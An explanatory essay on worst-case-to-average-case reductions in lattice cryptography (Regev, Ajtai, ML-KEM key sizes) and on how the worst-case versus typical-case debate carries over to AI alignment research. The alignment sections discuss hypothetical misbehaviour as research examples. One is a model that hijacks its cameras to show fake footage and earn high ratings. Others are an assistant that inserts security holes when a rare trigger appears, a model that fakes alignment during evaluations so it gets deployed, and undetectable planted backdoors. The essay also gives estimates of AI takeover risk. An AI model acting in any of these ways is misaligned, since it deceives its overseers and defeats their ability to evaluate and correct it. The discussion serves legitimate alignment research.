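The review group examined the resources the algorithm would need to attack the standards, and three unnamed researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack is completely impractical. One said that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". The group is independent of Anthropic, although The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) notes that the company had shared the findings with several members beforehand. Those members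 received the findings on 16 November, two weeks before the group published what it called an initial assessment. That is a short time for this kind of work. In July, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that Claude's attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher was correct.

The papers come with Lean 4 proofs of their main claims, so a computer can check the logic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, cautions that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily have the security implications that people attribute to it. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement describes the problem that cryptographers use. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told the Wall Street Journal that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist. That difficulty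 applies to estimates of the resources a real attack would need, but mathematicians can check a proof about running time without a quantum computer.

### The other three papers and unstructured lattices

Anthropic says the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, and the review group agrees that the papers strengthen the theory behind those lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says in general terms that the four papers show how solving one lattice problem helps solve another and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Both kinds of result can support a hardness assumption. A new reduction can show that breaking a scheme would also solve a problem that has resisted attack for longer, and a sharper estimate can show that a known method falls short of what an attacker needs. Neither kind of result proves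 that the problems are hard, since a proof that LWE is hard would also settle whether P equals NP.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026), also from November, pursues a related line of attack on plain LWE. It extends the kind of result that Bai and colleagues had for power-of-two moduli. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in conversation with the paper's author, who verified and simplified it. Like Bai and colleagues' algorithm, the new one needs more quantum samples than the known reductions from LWE supply, so it doesn't break plain LWE.

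### Classical subexponential attacks

The review group also mentions recent classical attacks on structured lattices that are slightly faster than exponential. According to IT-Administrator, these build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and are unrelated to Anthropic's algorithm. A faster 3-SAT algorithm doesn't help find a shortest vector in an arbitrary lattice, because the vector takes too many bits to write down. ML-KEM's secrets are much more compact, since their coefficients lie between −3 and 3 and each takes fewer than three bits.

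Some subexponential algorithms for cryptographic lattice problems are older than the refutation. In 2025 Ducas, Lynn Engelberts and Johanna Loyer proved that a method by David Wagner solves a version of SIS in about 2^(n/log log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Wagner's method repeatedly combines vectors to cancel some of their entries, much as Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's does. This version of SIS limits the size of the solution's largest entry, as does the version that ML-DSA's security relies on. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) cites their proof, and *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) treats LWE with small errors.

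The improvement over exponential time is small. With base-2 logarithms, log log n is about 3.3 at n = 1,024 and reaches 4 only at n = 65,536. Ducas and colleagues saw no threat to ML-DSA at its actual sizes. Wagner's method doesn't use ring multiplication, so its speed gives little evidence about whether structured lattices are weaker than unstructured ones.

### When the worst-case class is weak

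If the variants that Anthropic's quantum algorithm solves meet the conditions of the theorem by Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev, their reduction could use the algorithm as its Ring-LWE solver. This would give a quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in every ideal lattice of the ring in quasi-polynomial time. The theorem would remain correct, but it would no longer support the security of Ring-LWE, because the worst-case problem would be nearly easy for quantum computers. The theorem by Langlois and Stehlé would have the same consequence for module lattices of any rank at which the algorithm works.

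Even a sound reduction gives a weaker security guarantee if short vectors are easier to find in its worst-case class of lattices. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal this weakness, since the proofs for ideal lattices are as valid as those for all lattices. The proofs for ideal lattices rely on a stronger and riskier assumption, that short vectors are hard to find even in ideal lattices. An algorithm that finds short vectors in every lattice also finds them in ideal lattices, but an algorithm for ideal lattices may fail on all the others.

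The cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (June 2026) quotes an argument for using ML-KEM on its own, without a second layer based on elliptic curves. The argument was that Module-LWE has a worst-case reduction, "something neither RSA nor ECDLP had" (ECDLP is the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves). The reduction exists, but its worst case covers only module lattices over one ring. A designer who relies on it is assuming that the hardest lattices in this special family are hard.

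After the November release, Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. In a statement quoted by The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), it still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among "the strongest public key algorithms available". The review group recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers would break RSA and elliptic curves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that the group also recommended hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. The group asked NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. It also advised choosing the highest security level that an application can support, which for ML-KEM means moving from rank 2 to rank 4 while the degree stays at 256.

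## What the theorems guarantee at real key sizes

Ajtai's and Regev's theorems are asymptotic. They describe how running times grow with the dimension n, and an algorithm that takes n¹² steps counts as efficient because n¹² is a fixed power of n. But a real key has a fixed size, and at n = 1,024, n¹² is 2¹²⁰, which is far too many steps for any computer.

In concrete security, a scheme has 128 bits of security if T/ε is at least 2¹²⁸ for every attack that takes T steps and succeeds with probability ε. An attack that takes 2¹²⁰ steps therefore succeeds with probability at most 1/256. To get such a guarantee from a reduction, you have to know its tightness loss, which is how much running time it adds and how much success probability it loses.

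### Tightness loss

Suppose a reduction turns an attack with time T and success probability ε into an algorithm for the worst-case problem with time T′ and success probability ε′. The tightness loss is T′/ε′ divided by T/ε. The discrete logarithm reduction from the first section is nearly tight, with a loss of about 1. If a solver works on 1% of inputs, the reduction needs about 100 attempts, so T′/ε′ and T/ε are both about 100T.

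If the loss is 2⁴⁰ and the worst-case problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps, the reduction guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps. The scheme may be much stronger, because the loss may come only from the proof, but sometimes an attack can exploit the loss.

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein describes such an attack on his blog, cr.yp.to, against an early version of FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme that uses plain LWE. In the smallest parameter set, a random 128-bit message determined the whole ciphertext. An attacker with 2⁴⁰ ciphertexts for the same key can encrypt guessed messages and compare each result with all of them, so about 2⁸⁸ guesses are enough to decrypt one. The designers renamed that version and published a revised one. The security loss came from going from one ciphertext to many and did not involve Regev's reduction.

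### Regev's reduction in numbers

*Another look at tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2017) counts how often Regev's reduction calls its oracle, using the parameters of his encryption scheme. Suppose a decision-LWE solver needs nᶜ samples, works for one secret in n^d₁, and has an advantage of 1/n^d₂ over guessing. The reduction then calls the solver about n^(11 + c + d₁ + 2d₂) times.

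For n = 1,024, taking c = 1 and d₁ = d₂ = 12.8 makes each of the two probabilities 2⁻¹²⁸. The reduction has to try about 2¹²⁸ shifted secrets before it gets one the solver can handle, and detecting such a small advantage takes about 2²⁵⁶ runs. The remaining factor is n¹², or 2¹²⁰. Multiplying the three factors gives 2⁵⁰⁴ calls to the solver.

The best known quantum algorithm for finding a shortest vector in this dimension takes about 2²⁹³ steps. The reduction would be much slower than that algorithm even if the LWE solver took a single step, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a solver.

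The loss is smaller for a solver that always succeeds, because only the factor of n¹² remains. If the solver took 2¹²⁸ steps, the reduction would take about 2²⁴⁸, which is less than 2²⁹³. This comparison isn't fair either, because the 2²⁹³ figure is for finding a shortest vector, while the reduction finds vectors that may be about three million times too long, which is much easier.

In a master's thesis, Gates (2018) derived parameters from Regev's reduction that were about as small as those of ordinary LWE schemes. Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, points out that Gates treated approximate SIVP as if it were as hard as an exact lattice problem. According to Bernstein, Peikert in 2021 highlighted a claim that dimension 1,460 is enough, and that claim rests on the same mistake.

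Gärtner made the reduction more efficient and then looked for the smallest dimension at which it gives 128 bits of security. At that dimension, any successful attack would yield a lattice algorithm that beats the best known one.

| Assumption | Dimension n required |
|---|---|
| The best practical lattice algorithms are optimal | 39,419 |
| The same, with an encryption scheme that varies its error width | 32,890 |
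| The same as the first row, but the reduction costs no time | About 9,400 |
| Some lattices resist every algorithm without a proven running time | 5,782 |

Gärtner's introduction gives slightly smaller figures for the first two rows, 35,800 and 29,900. The dimensions in the table cover only attackers who can't get ciphertexts decrypted. Protecting against attackers who can do so requires a dimension of 104,056 with a fixed error width. The largest version of ML-KEM has dimension 1,024.

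In the first row, the reduction takes 2⁶¹⁴ steps and finds vectors within a factor of 2⁵⁰. The main obstacle is this approximation factor rather than the running time. Even if the reduction took no time, as in the third row, the dimension would still have to be 9,400, because the factor is so large that SIVP is easy in smaller dimensions. Increasing n eventually helps because the problem's difficulty grows faster than the factor.

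The estimates in the first three rows come from random lattices. Gärtner knows of no evidence that the worst lattices are much harder than random ones, so he can't assume any extra hardness when he sets parameters. The last row shows the most that such hardness could help, and the dimension is still more than five times that of ML-KEM-1024.

A scheme with n = 39,419 would be secure unless lattice algorithms improved considerably, but it would be very slow. Its random matrix would have about 1.6 billion entries of 34 bits each, or 6.6 gigabytes in total. Users could generate the matrix from a short shared seed instead of sending it, but they would still have to compute with all of it.

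The numbers are worse for Ring-LWE. *Concrete analysis of approximate ideal-SIVP to decision ring-LWE reduction*, by Neal Koblitz, Subhabrata Samajder, Subhadip Singha and Sarkar, analyzes the theorem of Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev. At n = 1,024 and the strictest of the paper's three security settings, the modulus must be at least 2⁷⁶ and the approximation factor is at least 2^81.5. In experiments, LLL typically gets within a factor of about 1.02ⁿ, or 2²⁹ in this dimension, so an ordinary computer can probably solve the worst-case problem. In the most lenient setting, the factor is still 2³⁰.

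### Error widths in deployed schemes

NIST published ML-KEM and ML-DSA in August 2024. Regev's theorem for plain LWE requires the error width αq to exceed 2√n, and neither scheme meets this condition. Dividing this width by √(2π), or about 2.5, gives the standard deviation in the last column.

| Scheme | Dimension n | Standard deviation of its errors | Standard deviation required |
|---|---|---|---|
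| ML-KEM-512 | 512 | 1.2 | 18 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 26 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,024 | 1.4 | 26 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | 640 | 2.8 | 20 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 1,344 | 1.4 | 29 |

ML-KEM can't simply use wider errors. Decryption adds about 1,000 products of small numbers, and the total must stay below a quarter of the modulus 3,329, or about 832. If those small numbers had a standard deviation of 18, the total would typically be around 10,000. A larger modulus would fix decryption but make the keys longer. Increasing the dimension doesn't help, because the required width grows with √n while ML-KEM's errors stay the same size.

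Arora and Ge's attack turns LWE with small errors into exact polynomial equations. ML-KEM-512 has errors between −3 and 3, so the equations have degree 7 and about 2·10¹⁵ unknowns. The attack needs roughly that many samples, but an ML-KEM-512 public key contains only 512. The attack therefore doesn't break ML-KEM, even though ML-KEM is outside the theorem's range.

### Setting parameters by the cost of attacks

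Designers instead estimate how much computation the best known attacks need and choose parameters that make this amount large enough. There are two main attacks on LWE. The primal attack builds a lattice with an unusually short vector that contains the secret and the errors. The dual attack looks for short combinations of the samples that cancel the secret, as the SIS solver did in the section on LWE.

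Both attacks use BKZ, a stronger variant of LLL that finds shortest vectors in blocks of β dimensions at a time. Larger blocks give shorter vectors but take exponentially longer. Gärtner estimates that one block takes 2^(0.2563β) steps on a quantum computer. Breaking ML-KEM-512 requires a block size of about 400, so a single block takes about 2¹⁰³ steps. A full attack must process many blocks and needs an enormous amount of memory.

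These estimates change as attacks improve. According to Bernstein, a 2010 paper proposed LWE in dimension 256 and expected attacks to take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Later papers each removed a few bits of estimated security, and FrodoKEM, which started from the same design, now uses dimensions of 640 and above. *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022), by the Israeli army's encryption centre, MATZOV, claimed that its improvements put Kyber and Dilithium (the future ML-KEM and ML-DSA) below their required security level. NIST had discussed the work with MATZOV for months and standardised both schemes anyway. Bernstein lists further speedups from October and December 2025 and a February 2026 paper that claims to save a few bits by using ML-KEM's module structure.

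FrodoKEM's designers wanted more theoretical support, so they avoided structured lattices and chose error widths with a different worst-case reduction in mind. This reduction uses only the classical half of Regev's proof. It starts from the problem of finding the lattice point near a target, given Gaussian samples from the dual lattice. Because the reduction never has to produce new Gaussian samples, the errors can be much narrower than 2√n.

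Even FrodoKEM's narrowest errors have a Gaussian width of about 3.5, at which Gaussian noise reduced modulo 1 is uniform to within about 3 parts in 10¹⁷. Avoiding algebraic structure makes FrodoKEM's public keys larger, at 9,616 bytes for FrodoKEM-640 compared with 800 for ML-KEM-512.

The alternative reduction's worst-case problem is less standard than SIVP because of the extra samples. Gärtner notes that FrodoKEM's designers use the reduction mainly as a qualitative argument and don't calculate which parameters it supports. He doesn't expect it to justify dimensions much smaller than his own. FrodoKEM's designers therefore also rely on attack estimates for their security levels.

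### Ajtai–Dwork, GGH and NTRU

The early lattice cryptosystems let us compare worst-case proofs with what happened to the schemes. Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork's cryptosystem had a worst-case proof. Its private key is a vector u, and its public key is a list of points whose inner products with u are close to whole numbers. To encrypt a 0, the sender adds up a random subset of the points and reduces the sum into a box. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks a random point in the box. The receiver decrypts by checking whether the ciphertext's inner product with u is close to a whole number, which indicates a 0.

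In *Cryptanalysis of the Ajtai-Dwork Cryptosystem*, Nguyen and Stern found the private key u by looking for combinations of public points that nearly cancel. In one dimension with u = 1/7, the points lie near multiples of 7. Suppose three of them are 21.1, 13.9 and 35.0. The first two add up to the third, so their nearest multiples of 7 must too. Here 21 + 14 = 35, which means the multipliers satisfy 3 + 2 = 5. The attacker doesn't know the multipliers at first, but enough of these relations determine them all up to a common sign. Linear algebra then gives u.

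In 1998, Nguyen and Stern recovered a complete key for the Ajtai-Dwork cryptosystem with n = 8 in under four hours. For n = 32, they ran only part of the attack. Each lattice reduction took less than four hours and gave 60 of the 32,767 relations they needed, so they estimated that one machine could collect the rest in under 100 days. At n = 32, the public key takes up 20 megabytes, and each bit of plaintext encrypts to 6,144 bits.

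The attack is consistent with the security proof, which shows that breaking the cryptosystem is at least as hard as finding the shortest vector in lattices where every vector not parallel to it is more than n⁸ times as long. At n = 32, n⁸ is 2⁴⁰. LLL is guaranteed to find a vector at most about 2¹⁶ times as long as the shortest, so in these lattices it is certain to find the shortest vector itself. This remains true until n is just over 100, where the public key would take more than 8 gigabytes, so at every usable key size the proof reduces from an easy problem.

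Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi's GGH cryptosystem had no worst-case proof. The private key is a good basis of a lattice, and the public key is a bad basis of the same lattice. The sender uses the message as coefficients to pick a lattice point, then adds 3 or −3 to each coordinate. Only someone with the good basis should be able to recover the lattice point.

In 1999 Nguyen noticed that adding 3 to every coordinate of a GGH ciphertext turns the errors into 0 or 6, so they disappear modulo 6. Linear algebra then gives the message modulo 6. Subtracting the known part and dividing by 6 leaves a much easier nearest-point problem, with errors of only ±½. Nguyen solved the designers' challenges up to dimension 350. The designers had chosen a bad distribution for the errors, which is the kind of flaw that a worst-case proof is meant to exclude.

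NTRU, first presented in 1996, also began without a worst-case proof. It uses polynomial rings and was much faster than the early LWE schemes. Researchers have found better attacks on it, and some parameter choices turned out to be weak, but nobody has broken the encryption scheme at well-chosen sizes. The American standards bodies ANSI and IEEE standardised it. Signature schemes that used similar ideas did worse. In 2006, Nguyen and Regev recovered private keys for one of them, NTRUSign, from its signatures.

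### The value of the theorems in practice

Micciancio and Regev acknowledge that setting parameters from the reduction seems overly conservative. They value the reduction mainly as evidence against structural flaws and as a guide to choosing the random distribution. GGH, whose errors had such a flaw, supports this view. So does Arora and Ge's attack, which appeared six years after Regev's theorem. A designer who had followed the theorem's condition on the error width in 2005 would have avoided that attack.

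The attack on the Ajtai–Dwork cryptosystem fits the view that attacks are likely to succeed only at small parameters, but those small parameters included every practical key. A designer can use this argument only after checking that real keys are large enough, and Gärtner's calculation shows that ML-KEM's keys are too small for it to apply.

Chatterjee and colleagues object to describing the theorems as a "true lower bound on security", as Peikert had done for a general audience. They also think theorists unfairly disparage NTRU for lacking a worst-case proof. Gärtner's results support both objections, and he concludes that the reductions are not a strong reason to prefer ordinary LWE schemes to NTRU. He also suggests that the theorem may have discouraged people from looking for non-lattice attacks on LWE, because in theory such attacks can't do better than lattice algorithms, although they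 could at real key sizes.

Bernstein calls worst-case to average-case reductions an alarm bell. If a solver for random instances can be used to solve every instance, an attacker can convert one target into many random instances and wait for an easy one. The standard square-root attack on discrete logarithms exploits this ability to randomize the target. Discrete logarithms in finite fields whose size is a power of two also have a tight random self-reduction, and they turned out to be weak. These examples are weaker evidence against Regev's theorem, which isn't a self-reduction and would give a real guarantee at a large enough dimension.

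The critics' proposal has not held up well either. Chatterjee and colleagues recommended that users with long-lived secrets choose parameters large enough for the reductions to give a meaningful security guarantee, and thought the overhead might be acceptable. Six years later, Gärtner's parameters for plain LWE required a matrix of several gigabytes.

For ML-KEM, the theorems support the general design, which hides the secret with fresh noise and uses a matrix that is uniformly random apart from its ring structure. They don't justify its narrow errors or its dimension, so confidence in the actual keys has to come from years of failed attacks. Neither the theorems nor the failed attacks show that the software is secure. Bernstein reports that ML-KEM's reference code needed three rounds of emergency patches because an attacker could learn secrets from its running time.

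The dispute affects how people deploy ML-KEM. Many connections over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so an attacker has to break both. In June 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force was voting on a specification for using ML-KEM alone in TLS, and the argument from worst-case reductions quoted in the previous section came from that debate. Bernstein opposed the proposal because the elliptic-curve exchange adds very little overhead and, if someone broke ML-KEM, would still protect the connection against attackers without a quantum computer.

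## Worst-case and typical-case assumptions in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, including in situations nobody checks. Developers can't write their intentions directly into a modern AI model, because they produce it by training, which adjusts billions of numbers (its weights) until the model's outputs score well.

Many different models could earn the same score, so alignment researchers face a choice like the cryptographer's. They can look for methods that work for any model that training might produce, or for methods that work for the models it probably will produce.

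### Three meanings of "worst case"

Sometimes "worst case" means the worst input to a given model. Suppose a coding assistant inserts a security hole whenever a request contains a rare combination of words, which appears in one in ten billion test prompts. A billion tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton explains that such probabilities matter because they can rise a lot when the inputs change. If one in a million real requests contains the combination, a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce a thousand security holes daily.

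"Worst case" can also mean the worst model that performs well in training. Paul Christiano gives an example in *My research methodology* (2021). An AI system predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan, and human raters score the predicted videos. The developers hope for a model whose plans improve the world. But another model might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows convincing fake footage. This footage can look better than any real outcome, so the model scores at least as well as the one the developers wanted.

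Finally, "worst case" can mean the worst state of the world around the model. A researcher might assume that AI companies won't cooperate at all, so any company that adopts an expensive safety method falls behind its rivals. Under that assumption, a safety method has to cost little more than the unsafe alternative.

These assumptions are independent. A company that pays people to attack its chatbot looks for the worst input to one model and learns little about what other models the same training could have produced.

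### Reasons for assuming the worst

The usual objection to worst-case thinking is that the scenarios are far-fetched. How much this matters depends on why someone is assuming the worst.

A flaw's rarity doesn't protect against an adversary who is searching for it. Suppose ten careful people review every plan an AI proposes, and one plan in a million contains something harmful that they would all miss. They are fairly safe if the AI proposes plans at random, but not if it is misaligned and clever enough to find such a plan.

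A different argument is that most of the models training could find are bad. The proportion of bad models does matter here, because training isn't aimed at producing one. If half the models it might find are fine, the developer has an even chance of getting a good one. It is therefore too pessimistic to treat training as an adversary, though treating a scheming model as a random draw would be too optimistic.

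Cryptographers make worst-case assumptions for another reason. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones, so the fact that eavesdroppers are rare is not an objection to it.

Researchers may also choose pessimistic scenarios because their work would make the most difference there. If the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances, a small advance raises p in proportion to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, so the same work raises p about 25 times as much at 50%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than she expects. The argument doesn't support pessimistic assumptions for someone who expects disaster, because she should prepare for a better world than she expects.

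Unlikely failures also add up. If a project can fail in a hundred independent ways, each with a 1% probability, the chance that at least one happens is about 63%.

### Christiano's failure stories

Christiano wants to rule out models that strategically deceive their developers and resist correction, which he calls egregiously misaligned. He alternates between proposing a training method and trying to tell a plausible story about how it produces such a model. He rejects the method if he finds one such story, even if he has no idea how likely it is. He also rejects methods that would make the AI uncompetitive.

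The hacked-camera example rules out training on human ratings alone. An obvious repair, giving the raters AI assistants that point out a plan's hidden consequences, could also fail. The main system might learn a world model too complex to break into pieces the assistants can check, and it would then know about events off camera that neither the raters nor their assistants could discover.

The next idea is to search only for models of the world that humans can understand. Christiano objected that the AI might simulate individual atoms and read the camera data from the simulation, without representing the things people care about. This scenario turned out to be inconsistent, because the computer would have to simulate itself in full detail. A less detailed simulation avoids that problem, so he still considers the method broken.

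Christiano's worst case is therefore the worst plausible case. A commenter on his post contrasted it with "typical-case" alignment, where researchers look hard for failures and are satisfied if failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome. If the standard for "plausible" is strict enough, the two approaches are nearly the same. Christiano replied that nobody needs to draw a firm line between plausible and implausible, since the remaining failure stories should become less and less plausible as the method improves.

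This way of working is fast because thinking of one failure is often easier than predicting how a method will behave in practice. Toy examples count too, since the method is supposed to work for them. In 2021 he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives every plausible story of how it could fail. He expected that failing to find one would also be informative, because it would probably reveal simple cases where misalignment seems unavoidable.

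### Whether the standard is too high

Many people told Christiano that he had set himself an impossible task, since any algorithm will surely go wrong under some conditions. That is certainly true for some tasks, such as predicting coin flips, where any fixed rule will be wrong every time on some sequence of flips.

Weaker guarantees can hold in the worst case, however. Suppose you have 100 advisers who each predict 10,000 coin flips. A standard algorithm picks an adviser at random to follow for each flip, favouring those with good records. For any sequence of flips, it makes on average at most about 152 more mistakes than the best adviser. The hope is that avoiding deliberate harm is more like this weaker guarantee than the stronger one.

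Christiano compares egregious misalignment to a malicious file that, when you unzip it, starts recording your keystrokes and sending them to a stranger. Careful programmers should be able to prevent this without studying which files people usually unzip. A commenter objected that misalignment is the default result of optimising hard for almost any goal, and that nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano accepted that it may be the default in some sense, but still thinks it is avoidable. The analogy is a reason to look for a solution, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

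A worst-case guarantee may be impractical even when it is possible. If the Nth failure of a model takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a search finds 23 failures in the first year and only one more in the second. Formal verification could cover every input at once, but it requires an exact definition of bad behaviour, which nobody has. Training a model to withstand attacks can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

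One reply is that the guarantee needs to cover only failures in which the model uses its abilities to do harm, not honest mistakes. A model acquires those abilities in training, so the relevant parts must be active on the training data, where researchers can inspect them. This would narrow the search, but only if they can understand what they find.

Worst-case research can also neglect the most likely failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano directs, partly concedes this by acknowledging that its approach may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

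In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the other 70–80% of cases, those methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them badly and lose control. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort reserved for fundamentally new methods.

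He went back to ARC anyway because he considers its approach the most promising backup plan. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that this chance and some smaller benefits together might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

### What ordinary testing can miss

The case for typical-case research starts from how engineers work. One commenter on Christiano's 2021 post observed that most possible bridge designs would collapse, yet you could reliably make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Only the designs people build matter. Another commenter answered that this works only because somebody can sketch a bridge that stands up, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for advanced AI. A third asked whether early bridges hadn't often collapsed, before engineers had thousands of examples to learn from.

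Researchers can learn from collapses if they survive and recognise them. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson describes recent progress in the field as almost entirely empirical and worries that methods supported only by experiments will stop working against a superintelligence. Any model that a reputable company releases will have answered in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. It remains unclear whether the model will act that way after deployment, on inputs unlike those in the tests.

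Christiano worried in 2026 that training may hide misalignment. If developers penalise bad behaviour, a model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour. A model whose real aim was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation, so further training might make it more capable without correcting its aim. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish it from an aligned model.

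Christiano still thinks existing methods have room to improve. Researchers can vary training details that don't affect performance and study how each changes the model's behaviour on new inputs. They can also monitor deployed models more closely. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that this will help much. He argues that most current alignment work consists of adjusting what models get rewarded for, and that recent hacking incidents occurred at roughly similar rates in all models although their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano answered that he thinks such adjustments are more likely to help than the commenter does, but neither offered a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

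### Average-case theory about large models

Some theorists now look for guarantees that hold for typical models but still cover rare failures. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's aim of estimating from a model's weights how often the model will cause a catastrophe, then training the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of neural network, some method of estimating from the weights is at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs. In the average-case version, accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights.

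ARC's method must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose you want to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If you check 1,000 numbers and 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. ARC would instead start from a heuristic argument that even and odd are equally common and that the result for one number is no evidence about another. It would then correct only for the numbers already checked, so the estimate would stay within about two parts in a hundred million of 50%. This caution matters for AI models because a model's behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

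"Average case" here refers to the weights, while ARC wants to catch failures that occur on rare inputs. This may be why the *Heuristic explanations* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of the field, lists the project's target as "Worst Case".

A trained network is different from a random one, so an estimator that is accurate for random weights may fail on it. ARC hopes to describe the structure that training adds and give this description to the estimator as advice. A network that is extremely unusual among random networks might be typical of some other distribution, just as 010101… is unusual among random strings but typical of alternating ones. ARC describes this as an attempt to turn worst-case instances of its problem into average-case ones. It says that the ideas are half-baked and that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example.

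If a network's weights hid its algorithm as well as an indistinguishability obfuscator hides a program, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore plans to monitor training and record each new structure in the network as it appears.

So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on a simple kind of network with random weights. Christiano says ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. David Matolcsi left ARC unconvinced after working there for 15 months. He writes in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that either the research direction is fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstands some of the basics.

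Aaronson discusses a related conjecture by Christiano. In one example, a network has 20 input bits and 10 output numbers, and an input is bad if all ten outputs are negative. If the outputs of a random network behave like coin flips, each input is bad with probability 1/1,024, so about 1,024 of the roughly one million inputs will be bad. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a random network to have no bad inputs. Christiano conjectures that whenever a network has no bad inputs, there is a short, checkable proof that it isn't just a random one.

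The conjecture combines both kinds of guarantee. A proof must exist for every network without bad inputs, but the check may wrongly accept a small share of random networks, say 1%. Aaronson is sceptical because he suspects that a network without bad inputs would usually lack them for some inscrutable reason. He and his student John Dunbar have worked out which random networks behave enough like coin flips for the question to make sense. For networks much wider than they are deep, each neuron's activation function must average to zero on Gaussian inputs.

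### Cryptography in the dispute

Both sides appeal to cryptography. Christiano compares his failure stories to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. Sceptics reply that security engineers improve their defences step by step without airtight guarantees, and that even confidence in RSA rests on many people having tried and failed to factor large numbers.

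A short 2025 note, *A perspective on AI safety*, proposes a compromise in which researchers state regularities they observe in large models as explicit average-case or worst-case assumptions, derive defences from them, and let attackers test the defences. For instance, they might assume that a certain pattern of internal activity accompanies every deceptive answer, or only 99% of them. If a defence failed, its designers could check whether the assumption was false or the algorithm was at fault.

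Few people in this dispute cite lattice cryptography, and those who do seldom mention its reductions. Aaronson comes closest, in a discussion of hidden backdoors. He describes a 2022 paper in which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argue that someone can plant a secret trigger in certain kinds of models and no efficient search will find it. The argument assumes that certain problems are hard, including Continuous LWE, a real-valued variant of LWE. Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have since pointed out technical issues with the paper, and Aaronson thinks the question needs more work. He also notes that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Without finding the trigger, a model could wrap itself in code that overwrites any output resembling a response to it.

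## Which parts of the lattice argument carry over to alignment

The lattice theorems suggest that alignment researchers may not have to choose between worst-case and typical-case assumptions. The argument has three steps:

1. For certain problems, Ajtai and Regev derived hardness on random instances from hardness in the worst case.
2. Alignment's worst-case and typical-case assumptions are of the same two kinds.
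3. The conflict in alignment is therefore only apparent, and a suitable theorem could derive one assumption from the other.

The first step is correct, although the theorems don't guarantee anything at the key sizes in use. The second step is wrong, because "worst case" has nearly opposite meanings in the two fields.

### Two opposite uses of "worst case"

In cryptography, a worst-case assumption is about algorithms failing. In alignment, it is about a safety method succeeding.

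| | Worst case | Average or typical case |
|---|---|---|
| A cryptographer assumes that | every efficient algorithm fails on some instance | every efficient algorithm fails on nearly all random instances |
| An alignment researcher demands that | the method works on every model or input not ruled out | the method works on the likely models and inputs |

For a single problem, worst-case hardness is a weaker assumption than average-case hardness, but a worst-case safety guarantee is harder to achieve than a typical-case one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely instances. Worst-case hardness holds if each algorithm fails on just one of them, while average-case hardness requires each algorithm to fail on nearly all of them. If the instances are AI models, a safety method must work on all 1,000 to meet the worst-case demand, but working on 990 might be enough to meet the typical-case one.

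In alignment, it would be useful to turn a method that works on most models into one that works on all of them. The opposite direction needs no theorem, because a method that works on every model also works on the likely ones. The lattice reductions contain a conversion from most cases to all cases. Cryptographers use it only to conclude that no efficient solver for random instances exists, while alignment researchers would want to apply it to a working method.

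*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* uses the example of an eavesdropper who reads every message, and the comparison with cryptography works for that example. But this is an assumption about attackers, and users of Regev's encryption scheme would have to make it even without his reduction. One commenter on the post added that worst-case assumptions are often much easier to reason about, and that proofs about average cases tend to come later. Another replied that this probably depends on the field.

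### What a reduction needs

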